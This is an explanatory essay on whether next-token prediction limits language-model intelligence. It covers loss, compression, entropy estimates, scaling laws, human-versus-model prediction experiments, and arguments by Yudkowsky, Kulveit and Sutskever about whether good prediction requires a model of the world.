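# Does Next-Token Prediction Limit Intelligence, or Does Better Prediction Require a Model of the World?

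## What next-token prediction is, and four meanings of "upper bound"

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, to estimate how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Training on this task, called next-token prediction, is the first stage in building systems such as ChatGPT. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions or writes software.

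Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction puts an upper bound on how capable language models can become. Some think a program that learns by predicting human writing can at best match the humans who wrote it. Others think there is no such bound, because good prediction depends on the things the writing is about. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "upper bound" to mean at least four different limits.

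### How a base model learns

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which ("ech", "id", "na") make up the word "echidna". The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which describes a family of models, reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a training text of trillions of tokens.

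For any stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. The model is nearly always a transformer, a type of neural network that turns tokens into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of fairly simple arithmetic. Adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, control that arithmetic. The weights start random, so at first the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary.

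The standard training score is the loss, which is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". In the example below, each word is one token, and the half-trained model's probabilities are invented to keep the sums easy.

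| Text so far | Next token | Its probability | Minus natural log | Minus log base 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| I really | like | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| I really like | chocolate | 1/32 | 3.47 | 5 |

The loss is the average of the fourth column, 2.54. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 12.7. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had faced 12.7 equally likely tokens at each step. A predictor that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. No predictor reaches this on real text, since some of it is unpredictable.

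Next, a procedure called gradient descent calculates, for every weight, which small change would have made the actual tokens more probable, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. If the model now gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/16 instead of 1/32, the loss falls to 2.31 and the perplexity to about 10. Training repeats this step a vast number of times, keeping whatever settings of the weights lower the loss, and nobody supplies a definition of chocolate at any point. Williamson reproduces samples from different stages of a small transformer's training on Shakespeare, each continuing the words "to be or not". After 200 steps the output is close to random letters. After 1,000 it has English words and a speaker's name in capitals, and by step 2,400 it runs "to be or not to be some of you shall know", which sounds like a play but doesn't make sense.

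One way to predict the next word is to count which words follow which in existing text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did roughly that in 1948. He opened a book at random, looked for a given word, wrote down the word after it, and repeated this with the new word. The method quickly fails with longer contexts, because most short sequences of words have never occurred anywhere. Williamson found that Google had no record of the phrase "tickled an echidna", so a predictor that only counts would have no basis for predicting "echidna" after "tickled an". A good predictor must carry something over from text that is similar but not identical, and the dispute is largely about what it carries over.

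A model's loss depends on the text and tokenizer used to measure it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this makes scores hard to compare between developers. The loss also describes a model only at the end of the prediction stage.

### Predicting and compressing are the same task

Lossless compression means storing a file in fewer bits (zeros and ones) so that a receiver can rebuild it exactly. It uses fewer bits for likely data than for unlikely data. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so doubling the probability of the token that comes next saves one bit. The last column of the table gives these bit counts. The three words together take about 11 bits, compared with 176 bits when they are stored as ordinary characters with their spaces.

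Arithmetic coding achieves this. The sender takes the line of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each possible next token, each as wide as that token's probability. "Really" came next, so the sender keeps its segment, 1/16 of the line, and divides that segment in the same way for the following token. "Like" leaves 1/4 of it, and "chocolate" leaves 1/32 of what remains. The final segment covers 1/2048 of the line, or 2⁻¹¹, so about 11 binary digits, plus one for rounding, are enough to specify a point inside it. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and reads off the tokens whose segments contain that point. The loss, summed over a text and measured in bits, is therefore the size of the compressed file. Training a predictor is the same as training a compressor, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes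 most of modern AI as ways of harnessing what that training produces.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Meta tested this with existing models in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded English speech, split it into 2,048-byte pieces, and compressed the pieces with arithmetic coding. Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, according to the paper's results table (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). Both sets of figures beat PNG, an image format that reached 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format that reached 30.3%. So what Chinchilla had learned from text also helped it compress images and speech. Prediction training does not always have this effect. Small transformers that the team trained only on Wikipedia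 compressed Wikipedia well but made the image files roughly twice as large.

Delétang and colleagues themselves raised the objection that the receiver needs the model too. Chinchilla's weights are about 140 times as large as the gigabyte they compress, and a program could "compress" any file to nothing by containing a copy of it. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, addressed part of this objection by testing models on news articles from 2026, published after the models' release. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, needed 0.60 bits per byte of text, compared with 2.47 for the conventional compressor zstd. But with its weights counted, even the smallest model needed about 4,800 bits per byte, while the uncompressed text takes 8.

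If the model learns while it compresses, nobody has to transmit what it learned. Sender and receiver start from the same weights and make the same adjustments after each piece of text. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, used this scheme to store a billion bytes of Wikipedia in 105.39 million bytes, including the decoder and a small set of starting weights, and placed second on a benchmark more than twenty years old. Because the total includes everything the receiver needs, the saving of nearly 90% must come from regularities the transformer found in the text rather than from a hidden copy of the file.

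Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. Delétang and colleagues did it by appending each possible next symbol to a text and measuring how much longer the compressed file became. A smaller increase meant a more probable symbol. The classic compressor gzip gave poor predictions this way. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves why a gap of this kind should appear. Code lengths come in whole bits, so each symbol's weight must be a power of two. A symbol with a true probability of 0.6 can't get an exact weight, and the small error recurs at every token.

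Their own construction avoids this for compressors that are *monotone*, meaning that the codes sort in the same order as the documents do alphabetically. Arithmetic coding has this property because its segments lie along the line in order. In the proof, the decoder receives random bits. A document with a code of length *L* comes out with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, so documents with short codes get high probabilities. Finding the probability of a next token requires knowing the share of random bit strings that decode to documents with a given beginning. When the code preserves order, those strings form one unbroken block, and a quick search finds its two ends. Otherwise they may be scattered among astronomically many others.

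The theorem ties prediction closely to compression. A predictor is δ-optimal if its expected loss over a whole document is within δ bits of the lowest possible. Any efficient δ-optimal predictor yields an efficient order-preserving compressor whose average output length is within δ + 2 bits of the shortest possible. In the other direction, any efficient order-preserving compressor within δ bits of the shortest possible average yields a δ-optimal predictor. The two extra bits are a total for the whole document, regardless of its length.

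Mazor and colleagues also show that the condition about order can't be dropped if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all cryptographers believe they exist. In that case, for some sources of text, a compressor can reach the theoretical minimum length, while every efficient predictor falls short by an amount that grows with the length of the text. This could happen with documents that print a long scrambled string followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor that has the whole document can store just the key, but a predictor works from left to right, so it has to predict the string before it sees the key.

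So "language modeling is compression" holds exactly for compressors that keep order, but not for compressors in general. The result also concerns ideal efficient algorithms. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that this whole line of theory does not yet give guarantees for any concrete language model. The theory does establish that lowering the loss is the same as finding a shorter description of the text. Whether that description has to include facts about the world is a separate question.

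### How a predictor writes, and what post-training adds

To produce text from these probabilities, the computer uses sampling. It draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1 they stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at 2 they become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Near zero, the computer almost always draws the most probable token. Learning to predict one token at a time doesn't necessarily make a model less coherent over longer passages. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, studied recurrent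 networks, an older type of neural network. They proved that, for any chosen passage length, optimising next-token prediction can produce a model whose passages no test of limited complexity can distinguish from the real continuation.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Williamson compares it to a "slightly lossy compression of the internet", which produces lies and insults about as often as its sources did. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards. They train the model further on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to Raschka, the model gains its knowledge during the prediction stage and post-training makes that knowledge accessible, though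 how much ability reinforcement learning itself adds is disputed.

### The dispute

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating humans reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but on its own "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. Their reason is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people already understand, so no existing human data can contain them. They expected AI systems to pass this bound by acting, experimenting and learning from the results.

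*The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) raises a different objection, about understanding. It holds that next-token prediction gives "no direct incentive to model causal structure", or what causes what, so a model might predict very well from surface patterns alone. The paper grants that researchers have found internal traces of world structure in such models, but regards them as implicit and tangled up with language.

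On the other side, Williamson compares two prediction problems. One hides a word in the opening of a 1909 children's algebra book. The text gives few clues, and the problem feels like a statistical game. The other hides a symbol in a proof from a graduate geometry textbook. Anyone used to proofs can tell that the symbol must name a point, but predicting which point with near certainty requires following the geometry on the previous page. Williamson concludes that prediction can encode "arbitrary amounts of understanding", and that a system that is very good at prediction must have some. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says more cautiously that a model trained to predict sufficiently varied text "may implicitly learn" how actions and their consequences work, and that training directly on records of interaction improves this further.

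These positions conflict less than they seem to. Silver and Sutton write about what the data contain and what imitation produces. *The Mouth is Not the Brain* is about what training pushes a model to learn. Williamson's example shows how much ability next-token prediction can use, but not how much any model acquires.

### Four ceilings

The *ceiling of the task* is the level of ability beyond which more ability no longer improves prediction. For a record of fair coin tosses, the ceiling is very low, because no predictor can do better than giving heads and tails a probability of one half each. For the documents with a scramble and a key, it is very high, because a predictor that could recover the key from the first part of the scramble would predict everything after that correctly. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor will recover the key. A task's ceiling can therefore be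 far above the ability that any learner reaches.

The *ceiling of the data* is the limit on what anyone could learn about the world from the text. If nobody has measured the depth of a certain lake, and no text contains evidence about it, no predictor could work it out, however skilled. Silver and Sutton's list of things beyond human data includes cases like this, but it also includes new theorems, which follow from axioms already printed in textbooks. Text can therefore contain enough information to work out something its writers did not know.

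The *ceiling of the learner* is the limit on what a given architecture and training method will in fact learn and compute. Shannon's word-pair method produced lines such as "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", and more books would not have helped much, because the method uses only the previous word to choose the next. A transformer given the same task and the same books does much better. One learner's failure, even if proven unavoidable, therefore doesn't settle what another learner could learn from the same text.

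The last meaning is the *ceiling of the output*, the limit on the quality of the text a trained predictor produces. For example, a model might be trained on schoolchildren's arithmetic homework, in which one pupil never carries the ten and writes 27 + 15 = 32. To predict that pupil's answer to a new sum, it helps to have learned both the correct method and the pupil's habit. But when sampled at a temperature of 1, the model will give wrong answers about as often as the children did, even though it may have learned all the arithmetic needed to do every sum correctly.

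## Is the task capped at human ability?

The simplest argument for a cap at human ability is that people wrote the training text, so a perfect model of those people would predict it perfectly. Such a model needs no knowledge or ability that people lack, so a predictor that has matched the writers gains nothing from further ability. The essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* presents this argument in order to reject it, using the genome of the next pandemic virus as an example. No human knows that genome, so it isn't in the training text, and knowing it wouldn't help anyone predict that text. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, calls the argument common, and its writer admits to having been confused about the point for a long time.

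If the argument is right, the task is capped at human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published a widely discussed reply in 2023.

### Writing a text and predicting it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that the people who write a text and the model that predicts it have different tasks, and that the model's can be far harder. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.) In steps, the argument runs:

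1. In training, a model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the exact token that came next. Probability spent on a different token is wasted, even if that token would have read just as well.
2. The person who wrote the text faced no such test. Whatever a person writes counts as human writing.
3. What comes next often depends on something the writer had and the reader lacks, such as the answer to a sum, the outcome of an experiment or several days for revising. In those places, predicting the text takes more ability than writing it did.
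4. The internet contains many such places.
5. Better predictions there lower the loss, whether or not any human could have made them.

So a model with exactly human abilities could still lower its loss by becoming more able.

Yudkowsky contrasts next-token prediction with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network only has to produce something realistic. If the real samples were lists of large numbers with their prime factors, it could choose some primes, multiply them and print the product with its factors. A next-token predictor can't choose the primes, because it has to predict text that already exists.

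Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes, as in "8633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but the predictor is given 8633 first and has to find the factors. Factoring is easy for small numbers, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product of two 300-digit primes in a feasible time. A predictor that can divide but can't factor would need nearly a thousand bits to encode the first prime, whose digits look random to it, and almost none for the second, which it can get by division. A perfect predictor would factor the product and need almost no bits for either.

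A list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from, works the same way. Hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of fixed length, are everyday examples of one-way functions. The writer of the list computed each hash from its text. To continue the list perfectly, a predictor would have to recover the text from the hash, either by inverting the function or by hashing plausible texts until one matched. Trying candidates is practical if the text is a common password but infeasible if it is a long random string.

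The writer of a scientific paper's results section copies out numbers from a finished experiment, while the predictor has only the introduction and methods. To predict the results, it would need to understand the subject well enough to work out what happened. As a commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* remarked, people who could do this wouldn't have needed to run the experiment. Similarly, a news reporter knows what happened that day, while the predictor would have to forecast it. In both cases some uncertainty would remain however good the predictor was. Unlike a product, which determines its prime factors, the earlier part of a paper doesn't determine the random variation in its measurements.

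In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". This takes no particular talent. But a mind that gave "mongo" a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words, and perhaps reading everything the speaker had posted on social media, would have to work out in extraordinary detail who was talking and how that person puts sounds together. Yudkowsky adds that such a mind could also play the speaker very well, and that this performance would not show it was only as clever as the speaker. He did not think that GPT-4, the newest model at the time, was anywhere near this level.

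People also spend hours or days writing and revising much of what they publish. But a transformer has to predict each token of the finished text in one pass through its layers, which is a fixed and fairly small number of sequential steps.

In all these cases, a person types things that come from somewhere else. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes this its main point, using games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person may have pasted the games onto a website, but predicting the next move well requires chess at Stockfish's level. The essay suggests imagining that "the entire universe" wrote the internet, with humans as only the part that touches the keyboard. The argument about the virus fails for the same reason. The genome of the next pandemic virus isn't online, but those of many earlier viruses are, and modeling the people who uploaded them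 would not be enough to predict the sequences.

### Objections to the argument

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the task is indeed not capped at human ability, but that this comparison was wrong. Human brains also learn partly by predicting. According to the theory of predictive coding, which Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes, the brain constantly tries to predict its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Predicting that input perfectly would be as unlimited a task as predicting the internet. Kulveit gave the example of a friend who analysed data from the particle collider that found the Higgs boson. To predict what would appear on the screen, the friend's brain needed a model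 of high-energy collisions.

"Being a human" could mean the task that human brains face, which is no more capped than text prediction, or it could mean the level at which people perform that task. In the second case, Kulveit says, comparing it with text prediction is a type error, because one is a level of performance and the other is a task. GPT-4 would fail at living a human life, and a human would fail at predicting text as well as GPT-4, but neither failure shows which of them is smarter. Similarly, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but that is very little evidence that the phone is smarter.

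In response, Yudkowsky gave a narrower version of the claim, that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He explained that the post was aimed at people who think training on human text can't make an AI any smarter than the text. Another commenter observed that on this reading the claim is true of practically every task, including playing chess and calculating digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant it that way. That makes the claim much less dramatic but hard to dispute. It would be strange if greater ability stopped being useful on a task exactly at the human level, and the fact that people wrote the text doesn't make this happen in next-token prediction.

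Kulveit's other objection was that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to what anyone will learn from it. People would gain a great deal by predicting lottery numbers, but they don't learn to do it. Being offered a million dollars to prove a famous conjecture in the next five minutes wouldn't make you any smarter. Every real predictor has limited computing power and has to use it where it lowers the loss most. Guessing "mongo" would be a poor use of it while there is so much text that is easier to predict. Kulveit expects a predictor to learn people's systematic mistakes, often by reproducing the process behind them, and to treat the random ones as random.

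One defender of the post replied that it was about whether greater ability would still lower the loss of a model that had already reached human ability, not about where a learner ends up. I think this reply succeeds for the task's ceiling but leaves open the learner's ceiling, which is what Kulveit was talking about.

Some of the examples may also set a very high ceiling for the task without helping a model approach it. If no efficient method for factoring exists, the lists of primes have this problem, like the documents with a scramble and a key, and products of 600 digits will never push any model towards greater ability. Chess is a better example because Stockfish shows that superhuman play is clearly possible, and a predictor's loss falls a little with each improvement in its play, long before it matches Stockfish. Results sections also reward partial success. If drugs of a certain kind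 work 70% of the time, a predictor that gives such a drug a 70% chance of working will have a lower loss on average than one that can only give it 50%.

A later reviewer of the post argued that it defends a weaker claim than its title makes. The examples support the claim that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, but the title says that GPTs *are* predictors and not imitators, which is a claim about what the trained models are like inside. Yudkowsky also wrote that, because the task is different from and harder than being a human, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. The reviewer pointed out that this conclusion depends only on the task being different, not on its being harder.

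### The entropy floor

Since even a perfect predictor would have some loss, the loss has two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + the predictor's avoidable error

If *p* is the true probability of each possible next token and *q* is the probability the model gives it, the equation is

−Σ *p* ln *q* = −Σ *p* ln *p* + Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

where each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Take a text that records the tosses of a bent coin, which lands heads 70% of the time. A predictor that gives heads 70% has a loss of 0.61. One that gives heads 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives heads 90% has a loss of 0.76. The first 0.61 is the entropy floor, and the rest is avoidable. As *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) explains, the entropy of the language is constant, so training can reduce only the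 model's error.

The floor is the score of an ideal predictor with unlimited computing time, so there is no reason to expect a human to come near it. Once the product appears in the text, its two prime factors add almost nothing to the floor, although a predictor that can't factor needs nearly a thousand bits for them. The coin tosses count in full because no amount of computing would help predict them.

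### Shannon's guessing game

The first serious attempt to measure the floor for English used a human predictor. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counted as a 27th letter. The person guessed until each letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, which began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the first guess was right for 79 symbols and the second for 8, while another 8 took more than five guesses.

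The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage. The guesser's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the text from the numbers alone. This is compression by prediction, with a person in place of the model. Most of the numbers are 1, so the list is much easier to compress than the letters.

The numbers don't fix the entropy exactly, because they show how the guesser ranked the letters but not how likely each one seemed. If the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess the other 20%, every letter might have been an 80–20 choice, which gives 0.72 bits per letter. Or 60% of the letters might have been certain and the other 40% an even choice between two, which gives 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that the entropy for an ideal guesser lies between two extremes like these. If *qᵢ* is the share of letters that took *i* guesses,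 the entropy is at most −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ* and at least Σ *i*(*qᵢ* − *qᵢ₊₁*) log₂ *i*.

For the main experiment, Shannon took a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The guesser could use a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. With no earlier letters, the bounds on entropy were 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter. When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right for 80 of the samples, and the bounds fell to 0.6 and 1.3 bits. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would need 4.75 bits.

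Shannon cautioned that these figures came from small samples and that the proof of the lower bound assumes a guesser who always names the letters in the best possible order, though rough calculations suggested that people's failure to do this didn't matter much. He also expected that structure extending over paragraphs and chapters might reduce the entropy further, and warned that the values for longer passages would depend more on the type of text.

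Later researchers tried to narrow the range. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, showed that in nearly all cases the guessing method can't reach the true value, however much data it uses. They had people bet on the next letter instead, at odds of 27 for 1. A player who stakes a share *p* of their money on the letter that turns up has 27*p* times as much afterwards, so the growth of the player's money shows the probabilities, which guesses alone don't. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, had computer models of known entropy play Shannon's game to see where the true value tends to fall between the two bounds. This put the entropy of English at 1.1 bits per character or less.

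With language models, researchers can play the game over much longer passages. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used four fairly small models, with 1 to 8 billion weights. After 100 characters of context, the models' scores lay within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had taken his results to mean that the entropy levels off at about that point, but on ordinary web text the models' scores kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The longer the context, the more tokens the models could predict with near certainty. The web-text results are even compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls towards zero as a text gets longer, though the decline is much slower than the early data suggested. The scores on poetry did seem to level off.

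### The constant in the scaling laws

AI developers have estimated the floor in another way, by training many models and extrapolating. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training. Both shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow, which leaves *E*. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69 and wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". A loss of 1.69 is a perplexity of about 5.4, or roughly 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character at four to five characters per token. That is near the bottom of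 Shannon's range, although Shannon used different texts.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the same formula again. They got an *E* of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that its own fit was poorer because its software had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so it stopped searching too early.

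The difference is large compared with what is left to improve. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size, the two formulas predict similar losses, 1.92 and 1.97, but the avoidable part is 0.23 under the first formula and only 0.16 under the second.

Correcting the software doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for all the versions of the formula that fit a set of results about equally well. In an artificial example, two versions had nearly identical fits, but their estimates of the computing needed to reach a certain loss differed by a factor of about 75. On four real sets of results, estimates from versions that fit at least as well as the standard one differed by factors of 14 to 146. These comparisons reached 300 times beyond the largest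 training run, whereas *E* describes a model of infinite size with infinite data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing grew.

More data of the same kind also wouldn't separate unpredictable text from text that is predictable but too hard for every model in the experiment. The fit assigns to *E* any loss that stays the same across those models. Some of that loss comes from truly unpredictable text, such as coin tosses. But if none of the models can factor large numbers, their loss on the prime factors stays the same too, and the fit includes it in *E*. The fitted constant could therefore be well above the real minimum loss.

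Wherever the floor is, it limits the score but not the ability that might produce it. To reach the floor, a predictor would have to draw every conclusion that the preceding text allows, which is far beyond any human. A model close to the floor may still have much to learn. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, and that a model learns to give those tokens a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/1000. This could be a major gain in ability, but it lowers the average loss by only about 0.0006, which is about 1/200 of the difference between the two estimates of *E*.

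### People against models

For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where people guessed each next token in random passages of web text and saw the correct token after every guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, scored 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, also beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

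People are at a disadvantage when predicting tokens because they aren't used to dividing words the way a tokenizer does. When the team counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. The team couldn't tell how much of this came from removing awkward tokens and how much from removing rare names, which models predict better than people do.

The first game also ignored how confident players were, which affects the loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second game 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one real and one produced by the small model GPT-2. They chose one of eleven confidence levels, from 1% to 99%. From these comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that human predictions had a higher perplexity than even the smallest version of GPT-2. This result is weaker than the first. Some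 players found the scoring confusing, people are bad at giving accurate probabilities, and the method tends to underestimate perplexity. The estimate also rests on only 120 passages.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* raises a further caveat.

 

The 2024 paper notes that models may predict better than people because they can store more general knowledge, and that a model that predicts well could still be poor at planning. Kulveit made a similar point about GPT-4, which he called "width superhuman". It has to predict the writing of all humanity, and no single person has read enough to do that. He suggested that if every human studied one other person's writing in depth, humanity as a whole would probably do better than the model.

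Even so, the experiments count against the argument that a predictor has nothing to gain once it has matched people. Small models already predicted better than the human players, and larger models did better still. But GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. A model can therefore be better than people at predicting text but worse at writing it.

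## Why better prediction should require the structure behind the text

Prediction rewards ability beyond the human level, but this doesn't show what a model learns as it improves. It could lower its loss by storing more turns of phrase, or by tracking the people, things and events that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument that very good prediction requires tracking these.

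In *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (Greenberg, 2022), Sutskever described a detective novel whose last page is about to name the culprit. A reader who has followed the clues closely can narrow the name down to two or three suspects. Sutskever argued that a model that predicts the name equally well must have understood something significant about the novel. He added that "understanding" is nebulous, but anyone can measure how well a model predicts the next word. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said more generally that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality." People's behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so he expected a good enough predictor of their writing to infer those too.

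The argument has four premises:

1. Text carries traces of whatever caused it. The clues in a novel depend on who committed the crime, and a weather report depends on the weather.
2. A predictor that tracks those causes has a lower loss than one that ignores them.
3. For a model of limited size, memorising enough text to match that loss would take more room than modelling the causes.
4. Training finds the cheaper solution.

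If all four hold, a model with a low enough loss must contain some model of the causes. Few people dispute that text has causes, but it is less obvious that a predictor has to track them, because shortcuts also lower the loss. For example, an experienced reader of detective novels may rule out a suspect who looks too guilty early on, without following the evidence.

### A coin that never appears in the text

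Suppose a source of text picks one of two coins with equal probability and then tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The text records only the results of the tosses.

Over many such texts, half the tosses are heads. A predictor that ignores which coin is in use can do no better than assign heads a probability of 50% on every toss, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, per toss. (Nats measure loss using natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.) A predictor given the coin's identity would have an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats per toss.

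A predictor that doesn't know can work it out with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability that explanation gave to what happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first two tosses are heads. The 90% coin produces two heads with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the 10% coin with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that the 90% coin is in use is now

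0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988

and the probability of heads on the next toss is

0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.890

The average loss is 0.693 nats on the first toss, 0.471 on the second and 0.408 on the third, and it then approaches 0.325. The total extra loss from not knowing the coin at the start is, on average, never more than 0.693 nats, however long the text gets.

So a predictor can't approach 0.325 unless it tracks the coin internally, but the tracking can be very simple. In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) uses a similar example, with coins of 80% and 20%, to show that the whole calculation depends on one number, the count of heads minus tails. With coins of 90% and 10%, the odds in favour of the 90% coin are 9 to the power of that number, or 81 to 1 after two heads. This running count is a small example of a *world model*, though it would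 be a stretch to call it an understanding of coins. Researchers use the term for internal states that track the things and rules behind the text and that the model uses to predict.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction extends the same method from two coins to every source that a computer program could describe. In outline, the ideal predictor considers all programs whose output begins with the text so far. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves its weight. If *M*(*x*) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*, then the weight of a continuation *y* is *M*(*xy*)/*M*(*x*). As the text gets longer, programs whose output doesn't match it drop out, and the remaining ones contribute to the prediction in proportion to their weights.

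Chedid explains that this predictor's total extra loss, compared with that of a predictor that knows the true source, stays below a fixed number of bits however long the text is. That number is roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. If this program is 1,000 bits long, the extra loss over a million tokens averages at most about 0.001 bits per token. The predictor's probabilities also converge to the true ones.

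This strongly supports the second premise, since the ideal predictor isn't told what the source is and gets closer to the source's probabilities only by predicting. No computer can run this predictor exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Chedid also stresses that there is no general mathematical equivalence between Solomonoff's predictor and a transformer.

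### When memorising stops paying

After 20 tosses of the hidden coin, there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 possible values of heads minus tails. A predictor that stored the right answer for every history would need about a million entries, while a counter could make the same predictions by tracking a single number, heads minus tails.

Modelling the cause of a text doesn't always take less space than memorising the text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) estimates that a network could probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space needed for a general method of addition, so memorising takes less space when there is little training text. But there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to add two ten-digit numbers. Branwen argues that GPT-3's training text contained far too many sums to store, so that after enough examples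 the simplest accurate predictor of arithmetic is one that does the arithmetic.

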